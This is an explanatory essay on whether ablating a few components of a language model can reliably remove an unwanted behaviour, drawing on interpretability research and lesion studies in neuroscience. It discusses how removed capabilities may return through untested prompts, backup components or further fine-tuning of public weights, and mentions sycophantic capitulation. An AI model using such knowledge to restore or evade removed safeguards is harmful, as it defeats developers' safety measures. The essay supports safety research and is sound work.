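# Can ablating a few components reliably remove an unwanted model behaviour?

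## Ablation and the argument for removing a behaviour with it

Ablation is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network does. Researchers switch the part off and compare the network's behaviour before and after. The method has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers have long used the effects of brain lesions as evidence of what each region does. Developers could also use ablation to remove unwanted behaviour from language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. If switching off one small part stops a model from producing insults, a developer could leave that part off for good and release the model without the behaviour.

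A test of this kind shows that the behaviour stopped on the inputs tested, with the rest of the model as it was at the time. A developer who relies on the removal also needs the behaviour to stay absent on untested inputs, and often after other people have trained the model further. Whether ablating a few components can achieve that depends on what else in the model could produce the same behaviour, which in turn depends on how the parts of a language model interact.

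### How a transformer computes

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raising one token's logit by 1 therefore makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other token.

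Between the text and the logits, the model carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that much later work on ablation uses. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed code for the token. It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and in each layer two kinds of machinery add something to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens: a head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the text, and adds a transformed version of the result. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites what was there. The vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of everything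 before it, and Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads and mₗ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives the logits.

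Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or one neuron inside it. Because these outputs add, the logit of a given token is a constant plus one term for each component, if the final rescaling is treated as fixed. The word can also cover other things that researchers ablate, such as a connection between two heads, a single weight, or a direction in the residual stream.

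The shared sum also makes the parts hard to isolate, because every later layer takes all of it as input. Ablating a head in layer 5 changes the input to the heads and MLPs in all the layers above, and may change their outputs. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative, so later layers may partly cancel a component's output before it reaches the logits.

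### Switching a component off

To ablate a component A, a researcher has to choose what to put in place of its output A(x) on input x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with zeros, mean ablation with the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation with A(x′), the output on some other input x′ picked at random. In each case the substitute carries no information about x, which is the condition that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set for what they call a total ablation.

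The choice matters a good deal because zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same large vector on every text, the later layers have adjusted to that vector in training, and zeros may give them an input unlike any they received then. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation, since zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

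Li and Janson split the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm from false or incoherent information in the value that replaces its output. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replaced the output with the constant that hurt performance least, a method they named optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, so that the right next word is "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, most of the damage under zero ablation was spoofing caused by the zeros.

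An ablation can stop an unwanted behaviour by disrupting later layers, in which case the ablated component may have had little to do with the behaviour. Controls help detect this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each set of ablated heads and MLP layers with a random set of the same size and mix of types, because removing any components reduces a network's capacity somewhat. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that abandon a correct answer, also ablates a direction that had failed its validation test. If that changed the behaviour too, the intervention would be disturbing the model in some general way.

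The method ablates a direction in the residual stream rather than the whole output of any head or MLP. Given a unit vector r, it subtracts the part of the residual stream z that lies along r, leaving z − (z·r)r. It does this at three points in every layer, so that no component can write along r anywhere in the model.

All of these ablations can be done at run time, by code that intervenes while the model computes and leaves the stored weights alone. The behaviour returns when the code is removed. The alternative is to change the weights themselves. Setting a head's output matrix to zero gives exactly the same result as zero-ablating the head at run time. A developer can also build the removal of a direction into the weights, as *The Pain Axis* (2026) did for its main runs. Pruning is more fine-grained and sets chosen individual weights to zero. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses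 Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned some models, fine-tuned them (trained them further on a small new set of examples) and then tested them again. Resample ablation can't be built into the weights because it needs a fresh substitute on every run, so it is useful only for measurement.

How much the difference matters depends on who runs the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep run-time code in place. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the code. Deleted weights stay deleted in every copy, although further training can fill them in again.

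### Direct and total effect

An ablation has two effects that are easy to confuse, and McGrath and colleagues define both with the do-notation, which comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Write Y(u) for the output of interest on a prompt u, say the logit of the right token. Write do(Z = z′) for the act of setting component Z to the value z′, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Let M stand for all the other components and m(u) for the values they take in the intact model. Then:

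total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

The researcher measures the total effect by letting every later component recompute its output from the changed residual stream. They measure the direct effect by freezing the other components at their old values, so that the output loses only Z's own contribution.

In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If that logit is 4.0 in the intact model, ablating the head with everything else frozen lowers it to 3.5, a direct effect of −0.5. Ablating the head and letting the later components react lowers the logit only to 3.8, a total effect of −0.2. The later components restore 0.3 of the lost 0.5, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head may add nothing to the logit itself but prepare information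 that later heads need, in which case its direct effect is zero and its total effect is large.

Removing a behaviour depends on the total effect of an ablation, including how later components respond, because the rest of a model in use isn't frozen. This counts in favour of ablation, since if the behaviour stops, the later components' response on those inputs was not enough to restore it. But the total effect is measured on one prompt at a time, and another prompt may activate components that contributed nothing in the test. A small total effect is also poor evidence that a component was inactive. The component may have produced the behaviour by itself in the intact model, with another taking over after the ablation.

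### Capabilities and dispositions

A developer may want a model to be unable to design a pathogen, or may want it to stop flattering people. The first aim concerns a capability and the second a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities, also called dispositions, as what it tends to do. Alignment is itself a disposition under this distinction. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

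*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a model as having a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above some baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training. An average is too lenient a test of removal, because if a model refuses or fails at 99 phrasings of a dangerous request and succeeds at one more, a person who wants the answer needs only that one. Removal should be judged by the best performance anyone can draw out, and by that test a latent capability is still present.

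A disposition is a matter of rates across situations, and those rates can be too high or too low. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. In the usual model of a capability, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness of the curve and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is likely only while θ lies inside a band. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a reckless system and an overcautious one both choose badly. Ablating all of an overcautious model's caution would make it reckless.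 Likewise, a model with no tendency left to agree with its users would be useless whenever the user was right.

A capability has been removed when no prompt or steering brings it back, while a disposition has been removed when its rate is low enough in the situations that matter, even if the model can still produce the behaviour on request. To test whether ablation removes a disposition, the model must show the behaviour beforehand. *The Pain Axis* ablated directions that produce expressions of distress when amplified. As the paper points out, its models showed no distress on neutral prompts to begin with, so finding no change after ablation reveals little.

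### The removal argument

How many components count as "a few" depends on the unit. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) counts connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 11,611 in the paper's way of drawing the network. Its search for a way to stop toxic text settled on 12 connections, about 0.1%, with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation. The five main models in Li and Subramani have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so 1% of a model can mean a handful of heads and layers or a few thousand neurons. A single direction counts as one item, but ablating it involves changes at every layer.

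"Few" can usefully mean a fixed set of components, chosen in advance, that is a small enough share of the model for the rest to carry on with its ordinary work. These two requirements tend to conflict. Li and Subramani listed the most important tenth of the parts for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then measured what share of each list recurred in at least half of the examples. By one method of scoring importance, the median share was 88.6% when the parts were heads and MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were neurons. But the heads and MLP layers that recurred for one task were largely the same ones that recurred for other tasks. By the same scoring method, ablating another task's set harmed performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own set.

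"Reliably" means that the behaviour stays below a rate fixed beforehand, on inputs from ordinary use and on those an adversary picks, even after any further training people are likely to give the model. The rate depends on the harm, since one lapse in a thousand might be acceptable for rudeness but not for weapon recipes. If a developer tests 1,000 random prompts and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for prompts drawn in the same way.

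The argument from a successful ablation of one or more components (C) to the reliable removal of a behaviour (B) needs four premises.

1. Ablating C stops B on the tested inputs.
2. It would also stop B on untested inputs, including ones chosen to bring B out.
3. No other part will supply B, either at once or after further training.
4. The model can spare whatever else C does.

Therefore, removing C reliably removes B.

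The nearest published version is Li and colleagues' definition of behaviour removal. They treat a behaviour as a distribution of texts that the model predicts well. Removing it means making the model predict those texts badly (efficacy) without making it worse at any behaviour that doesn't overlap with it (specificity). Efficacy covers premise 1 and much of premise 2, but doesn't account for an adversary who looks for the worst case. Specificity is premise 4. The definition doesn't cover further training. Li and colleagues do describe the ablated connections as a cut through the circuit that produces the behaviour. A complete cut, one that crossed every route to B, would make premise 3 true of the model as it stands. But the search selects connections whose ablation works on its examples, so it may leave open any route those examples never used.

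All four premises can fail. Premise 1 fails if B only seemed to stop because it continued in a form that the score did not measure. Premise 2 fails if some other input produces B by a route that does not pass through C. Premise 3 fails if a later component takes over after C is ablated, or if a little fine-tuning restores an old route to B or creates a new one. Premise 4 fails if C also contributes to behaviour that the developer wants to keep.

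A researcher can check premises 1 and 4 by running the ablated model, and can try to refute premise 2 by searching for inputs that bring B back. Premise 3 is harder to check because it is a claim about every part of the model that the experiment left unchanged. How strong premise 3 needs to be depends on B. If B is a dangerous capability in a model whose weights are public, premise 3 has to hold even when people retrain the model to recover it. If B is a bad habit in a model that only its developer can train, it may be enough that B does not return during ordinary further training.

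## What a lesion shows about the part that was lost

Lesion inference is reasoning from the loss of an ability after damage to what the damaged part did. Neurologists used it long before anyone could ablate a network. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca reported on a patient nicknamed "Tan", after almost the only syllable he could still say, who had damage towards the front of the left side of the brain. Patients like him understand speech fairly well but can't produce it, and Broca inferred that producing speech depends on the damaged region.

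Researchers still widely use the lesion method because a lesion can show which brain areas are necessary for a task, whereas a scan taken during the task shows only which are involved, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) calls the method a foundational approach to linking structure and function in patients.

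Ablating a component and watching a behaviour stop is lesion inference applied to a model. The result directly supplies only premise 1 of the removal argument. Work on brains and deliberate tests on artificial systems give a fair idea of when it is a mistake to infer the other premises from the same result.

### Single and double dissociation

A deficit by itself is weak evidence about function, because a badly injured patient may do poorly at everything. Neuropsychologists therefore look for dissociations, in which a patient does much better at one task than at another. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a single dissociation in a patient known as KT, who could read 100% of regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint", whose pronunciation breaks the usual rules. The brain might have one system for applying spelling rules and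 another for remembering whole words, and KT might have lost part of the second. Or there might be a single reading system, and any damage to it shows up first on irregular words because they are harder.

Another patient, WB, had the opposite problem. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The two patients form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain it, because then both patients would have had more trouble with the same kind of word. Many neuropsychologists took the pair as evidence for two separate reading systems.

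Some double dissociations are still misleading. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource, and performance on them falls along different curves as the resource shrinks. A mildly injured patient might then do better at task 1 than task 2, and a severely injured patient better at task 2 than task 1, although both have damage to the same system. In that case, the mildly injured patient will outscore the other at both tasks. KT and WB don't fit that pattern, because KT was far better than WB at made-up words, while WB's score on real words was nearly double KT's score on irregular ones.

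### The assumption that everything else works as before

Inferring two reading systems from patients KT and WB requires four assumptions. The mind must consist of separable parts, and damage must be able to affect one part while sparing others. People must share the same basic arrangement of parts, or comparing two patients would be pointless. Finally, the damaged mind must be the normal mind with something missing, so that the remaining parts work as they did before.

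*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects that a striking dissociation may come from some peculiarity the patient had before the injury. Others argued that data from patients can't constrain theories of normal thought unless the theories are about anatomy and physiology. Caramazza (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?*, replied that these critics had confused objections to any empirical science with objections specific to neuropsychology, and that the latter were unfounded. His defence rests on examples in which impaired performance helped to decide between theories. Kosslyn and Intriligator, in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?* (1992), accepted that the approach was possible but thought it unlikely to succeed unless researchers combined it with computational and neural evidence.

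The most damaging criticism is of the assumption that undamaged parts go on working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality assumption" and argued that it is probably false in general. Her evidence was three dissociations: a selective loss of knowledge about living things, a difficulty in disengaging visual attention, and a loss of overt face recognition. For each, she compared what it would imply about the normal mind with and without the assumption, and found the account without it more plausible.

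Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned whether her computer models violated locality at all. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argued that a theorist could give up locality without accepting that every part of the brain stores a little of everything. But there is long-standing physical evidence against locality. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* describes diaschisis, in which a region far from the injury loses activity because it no longer receives input from the damaged region.

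When part of a language model is ablated, locality holds for the weights of the remaining components, which don't change, but not for their outputs, because later components read an altered residual stream. Individual differences are mostly not a concern, because the researcher compares the ablated model with an intact copy of the same model.

### Lesions in networks small enough to check

Nobody can check how a patient's mind was organised before the injury, but researchers can check this in an artificial network, or at least come much closer. Several groups have used such networks to test whether the effects of a lesion show what the lost part did.

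Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, gave small networks a task loosely like reading, with a rule and an exception. The network received eight bits and had to reproduce them, except that when the first four were all the same it had to flip the last three. This gives 224 patterns that follow the rule and 32 that follow the sub-rule. Between the inputs and outputs the network had 16 hidden units, or internal neurons, which is twice as many as the task requires. Different kinds of damage to one trained network had these effects:

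| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on sub-rule patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights rescaled together | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation in a network built without separate modules for rules and exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater attributed it to the network's size. A few units and connections had so much influence on the output that losing any one of them ruined performance on some group of patterns, although none had an identifiable function of its own. Bullinaria and Chater also counted dissociations in 10,000 cases with completely random weights, where there was no skill to lose. They found 85 differences so large that chance should have produced about one.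 With patterns based on a different rule, the count fell well below chance. So the choice of task can create or hide dissociations even without any learning.

In later work, Bullinaria calculated each hidden unit's contribution to an output as a fraction of the total, which is close to measuring a component's direct effect as a share of a logit. In networks with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total because others cancelled them, but hardly any were in networks with 100. As the networks grew, the double dissociations became single ones in which irregular items were always lost first.

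This happens because of how the networks learn. Training on "dint" also improves the network's reading of "tint", because the same changes to the weights suit both, while training on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Changes that suit many words add up, so regular words end up with a wide margin before an output counts as wrong. Damage shrinks every margin, and irregular words fail first because their margins are smaller. A single network with no separate routes can therefore reproduce KT's pattern, including the kinds of mistake such patients make, but it can't reproduce WB's.

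The small-network effect disappeared only when networks had tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Even then, Bullinaria could produce a double dissociation with two kinds of damage in carefully chosen amounts. To do so, he showed a network the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones, which balanced the advantage of frequency against that of regularity. He also discusses a model of reading by the psychologist David Plaut, in which cutting connections in one place mainly impaired the reading of abstract words and cutting them in another mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Both places took part in reading both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement about this case is whether to call the two places modules.

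Language models are enormous by these standards, but the share of the output that one ablated part supplies matters more than the size of the model. A whole attention layer may supply a lot and a single neuron usually supplies very little, so a dissociation found by ablating layers is more suspect than one found by ablating neurons. If the damage is random, failing to find a dissociation is also weak evidence that the network lacks separate modules. Bullinaria and Chater point out that a network could contain two separate modules of 100 units each among 400 units, and a large random lesion would almost never destroy one and spare the other.

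Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined what each unit in a network encoded as well as the errors caused by removing it. They trained 20 networks of the same size on the same rule and sub-rule task, then ablated each hidden unit in turn by fixing its activity at zero. In an average network, about five of the 16 ablations did more harm to the sub-rule patterns and about four did more harm to the rule patterns. The rest harmed both about equally or neither. In the network they describe in detail, ten units each encoded a single input bit, and ablating them mostly hurt the rule patterns. Three units encoded the sub-rule, and ablating them hurt the sub-rule patterns. The last three had no interpretable structure, and ablating them did almost nothing. A measure of how specialised each unit was accounted for 78% of the variation in errors.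 So networks do learn to divide a task among their units, and ablation detects a good part of that division.

Ablation can also reveal only part of what a unit does. Medler and colleagues trained another network to classify logic problems. Ablating hidden unit 5 caused 192 errors on "if … then" problems and none on "not both … and" problems. The unit's activity showed that it was tuned to both kinds, so the errors alone would have suggested too narrow a role. Presumably other units could handle "not both … and" problems without it.

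### Ablating every part, one at a time

These difficulties would remain even if researchers could ablate every component. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled, which might lead a neuroscientist to conclude wrongly that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

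Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and found some that stopped only one of three video games from starting. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that those transistors are specific to that game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, which one game happens to need at start-up and the others don't. There is no reason to expect the same pattern with a fourth game.

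The result is less of a problem for someone who only wants to prevent Donkey Kong from running, because disabling the transistor does stop the game, whatever the transistor is for. But it casts doubt on premise 4, since many programs that nobody tested may depend on an operation that the other two games don't need. Similarly, a component that seems specific to insults in a test with three or four comparison tasks could turn out to be essential to many tasks outside the test.

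A chip is a harsh comparison because it has no learned structure and little spare capacity. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) used a small network that had evolved through simulated selection to play Space Invaders. The network took in 12 numbers describing the screen and chose among six actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned something but was still a poor player.

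When Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated the network's neurons one at a time, two input neurons seemed to be the important ones, and neuron 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. They then cut connections one at a time, and the most harmful cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though removing the whole neuron, including that connection and ten others, had done no damage. The connection probably restrained the neuron, and cutting it let the neuron disrupt the others. In Li and Janson's terms, most of the harm would be spoofing, which comes from a bad signal, and little would come from missing information.

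To get a fairer ranking they ablated the parts in many combinations and calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are intact. Put all the parts in a random order and add them one by one. The Shapley value of part i is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = average over orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

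where S is the set of parts that came before i. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network. If either of two neurons could earn 100 points without the other, ablating one of them would cost nothing, but each would have a Shapley value of 50. Trying every ordering is impossible for all but the smallest networks, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000. Neuron 0 now came first. They also found a handful of pairs in which ablating one part restored play that the loss of the other had disrupted.

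A Shapley value is a better guide than a single ablation to how much a part contributes to a behaviour, but it doesn't tell a developer what to remove. It averages over many networks with large parts missing, and the developer will release only one of them. It does show how much the effect of losing a part depends on which other parts are present. Testing every combination is impractical in a language model. The model with the most components in Li and Subramani's main set has 1,188 heads and MLP layers, which form 705,078 pairs and about 279 million sets of three.

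### When a second lesion restores what the first removed

Pairs like those in the Space Invaders network occur in animals too. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes experiments, published in 1966, in which the neuroscientist James Sprague removed a large area at the back of the cortex on one side of cats' brains. The cats stopped turning towards things on the opposite side. By ordinary lesion inference, orienting to that side depended on the missing cortex. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and head, on the side where the cortex was intact, and the cats regained some of their orienting. A second lesion that relieves the effects of an earlier one is called a paradoxical lesion, and this case is known as the Sprague effect.

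Sprague thought that one colliculus had been inhibiting the other, which could direct orienting by itself once the inhibition was gone. He was roughly right, but wrong about where the inhibition came from. *Seeing without a Scene* (2024) recounts that later researchers injected a chemical that disables the neurons in the colliculus but spares the nerve fibres running through it, and the effect did not appear. The inhibition comes from the substantia nigra, deeper in the midbrain, along fibres that pass through one colliculus to reach the other. Removing the first colliculus had cut those fibres. Something similar can happen in a transformer when a researcher ablates a direction in the residual stream, because this also deletes whatever earlier components had written along that direction for later ones to read.

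There seems to be a human parallel. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* reports an adult with a midbrain tumour who had stopped noticing things on the left, and who recovered after further damage to the superior colliculus on the side opposite the original lesion. One patient is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) reversed a deficit in a simulation of word repetition by altering the model's balance of excitation and inhibition.

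Sprague's cats still had a part that could produce the behaviour, but inhibition was suppressing it. If ablating C stops a behaviour in a language model for the same kind of reason, the behaviour will stay suppressed only as long as the inhibition lasts. Later pruning the model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose, could accidentally remove that inhibition.

A lesion may have no effect even when the lost part can support the behaviour. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (2015) reports that, in monkeys, damage to the superior colliculus alone did not impair detection of a spot of light, while damage to the primary visual cortex caused a loss that faded over a month or two. When both lesions covered the same part of the visual field, the animals were completely blind there. The colliculus could therefore support detection,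 but losing it made no difference while the cortex was intact.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, asked how common such errors should be given the way brains are wired. They simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex, tracked the resulting drops in activity elsewhere, and applied each of the standard forms of inference to the results. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. They also built a simple network that reproduced normal orienting, its loss, and its paradoxical return. They showed that lesion effects could reveal in detail which structures did what if the investigator had a precise definition of function and knew the connections. They concluded that knowing the connections was necessary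 but not sufficient. People who study language models are well placed to know the connections, since they have every weight.

### Strokes and chosen ablations

Studies of brain lesions have a source of error that a well-designed ablation of a model avoids. Most human lesions come from strokes, which damage whatever the blocked artery supplied. Neighbouring regions supplied by the same artery tend to die together, so both will be associated with a lost ability even if only one matters.

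Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how much error this introduces into the maps. They took brain images from 581 stroke patients and invented a deficit for each of 90,469 points in the brain. A patient counted as having the deficit if the stroke covered that point. The standard analysis, which tests each point separately, misplaced the deficits by 15.7 mm on average, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors followed the branching of the arteries, so adding more patients or repeating the study would reproduce them. In one simulation, damage to either of two areas caused a deficit, and the analysis placed it mostly outside both, in a third area that other researchers had proposed as the site of a real disorder. A method that considered the whole pattern of damage at once correctly identified both areas.

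Mah and colleagues note that small, separate lesions would also solve the problem, but that these rarely occur naturally. In a model, a researcher can make as many as they like by ablating one component, restoring it and then ablating its neighbour, so no hidden pattern of joint damage determines which parts are lost together. The problem can return if the researcher ablates units that are too large. Moore and colleagues point out that lesion studies can't separate the functions of regions that are always damaged together, and the same is true of the heads in a layer if a researcher only ablates whole layers.

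### What the deficit is evidence for

The effect of a precisely chosen lesion can still be ambiguous. Chater gives an example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). A person stands to write on a blackboard and stands to pick fruit, using the right hand for both. If they injure the right hand, they can't write but can pick fruit with the left. If they injure their legs, they can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the legs and the right hand are equally involved in both tasks. It arises only because each task has a backup for a different part.

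This bears on premise 3 because a deficit depends on what the remaining parts can do as well as on what the lost part did, and what the remaining parts can do may change. In Chater's example, someone with an injured right hand might learn to write with the left within a few months, and a model may be able to compensate similarly with further training. In an extreme case, Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining fully compensated for damage whenever one of their networks had more units than the task needed.

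A double dissociation can still support separate modules as the best available explanation without proving them, and the support is stronger when the rival explanations are weaker. Work on artificial networks has mostly added rivals. For reading, it also weakened one, since a single network could account for KT but not for WB, which is evidence for something like two systems. Bullinaria and Chater likewise treat a double dissociation as one piece of data among others, with no special authority. *From Action to Cognition* (2021) adds that the main achievement of lesion studies has been to identify the component operations of thought, and that researchers could often do this without caring exactly where the damage was.

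A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know where to cut, but doesn't need a theory of what the part contributes. A clean ablation shows that the behaviour depended on the component, on the inputs tested and with the rest of the model unchanged. Sprague's cats depended on their visual cortex in this sense until a second operation changed the rest of the brain. In a model, the parts the ablation left in place determine how long the dependence lasts, including parts that showed no effect when they were ablated alone.

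## Redundancy, degeneracy and the parts that must be removed together

When ablating a part has no effect, the part may be idle, or another part may be doing its job. Biologists distinguish two ways the second case can happen. Redundancy means having spare copies or surplus capacity of the same kind. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can produce the same result. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with twin engines has redundancy, and one with sails and oars has degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's 2001 paper, *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, helped spread the term "degeneracy" in biology.

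Whether parts are redundant or degenerate affects how hard a behaviour is to remove. Redundant parts, like twin engines, share weaknesses. If two attention heads write along the same direction in the residual stream, for example, ablating that direction disables both. A redundant copy also has no other function, so deleting it does little damage. Degenerate parts, like sails and oars, have no obvious weakness in common, and a search for components that resemble one would miss the other. They usually have other functions too, so removing them all is more likely to break premise 4 of the removal argument, that the model can spare whatever else the ablated parts do.

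Degeneracy seems to be common in brains. In *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit and Matheson (2022) cite a study in which native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic equally well while activating markedly different areas. They are more doubtful that redundancy explains recovery from brain damage. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so it is unclear why the spare part would have been underused before the injury. That argument doesn't apply to language models, because developers fix a model's size before training and spare copies require no extra resources.

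### Two ways to read a word aloud

Reading aloud is a standard example of degeneracy. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* that a reader can pronounce a regularly spelled word either by applying spelling rules or by recognising the whole word. The dual-route model holds that people have both systems. The patients KT and WB seemed to support this model, and *The reading brain* describes it as one of two dominant theories. Under this model, made-up words need the rules, because the reader has no stored pronunciation for them, and irregular words need whole-word recognition. Only familiar, regular words such as "mint" can be read either way.

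So whether a lesion seems to matter depends on the words in the test. KT had trouble only with irregular words, so a neurologist who tested only regular words would have found nothing wrong. One who tested only irregular words would have seen a severe reading problem and might not have guessed that KT could still read most ordinary words. A developer testing an ablation can make the second neurologist's mistake. If every test prompt happens to need the same route, ablating that route stops the behaviour throughout the test but leaves it intact on any prompt that another route can handle.

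There is some anatomical evidence for separate reading routes. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, describe three patients with damage on the left side of the brain. Two had damage to only the putamen and insula, which lie deep in the brain, or only the parietal cortex, towards the top and back, and could read normally. The third had damage to all three structures and read poorly. Friston and Price infer that one reading pathway runs through the putamen and insula and another through the parietal cortex, and that either is enough for normal reading.

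Three patients can't settle this, because the third had damage in more places than the others. All these regions may contribute to a single reading system that fails once it has lost enough of them. But Friston and Price also cite a study of healthy readers in which people with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex, as one would expect if people relied on one pathway or the other.

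*Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes another patient who could still identify familiar words despite extensive damage to an area that skilled readers normally use. The patient relied on a pathway through the left temporal lobe that healthy readers also have. Nobody knows how many such pathways there are, but *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, a survey of brain imaging studies of language, predicts that theories of reading are still missing many of them.

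### Why a function may have no necessary area

Brain mappers once hoped to find the areas that were both necessary and sufficient for each mental function. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes how they planned to do this by combining two kinds of evidence. An area was necessary if damage to it abolished the function, and scans of healthy people doing the task were supposed to show which areas were sufficient.

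Degeneracy defeats this plan because when either of two areas can support a function, the function survives the loss of either one. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, argue that the usual methods can't detect this. A healthy person may activate both areas during the task, so a scan doesn't show that one would have been enough. A patient with damage to only one area may perform normally, so the lesion seems irrelevant. They propose alternating between scans and lesion studies, and scanning patients as well as healthy people. For example, scanning a patient who can still do the task despite a lesion may suggest which other area supports it, and researchers can then look for patients with damage to both.

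Friston and Price give the probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a patient has damage to area 1 and to area 2, and suppose that the two kinds of damage occur independently. Then:

if the function needs both areas, P(deficit) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

if either area is enough, P(deficit) = p₁p₂

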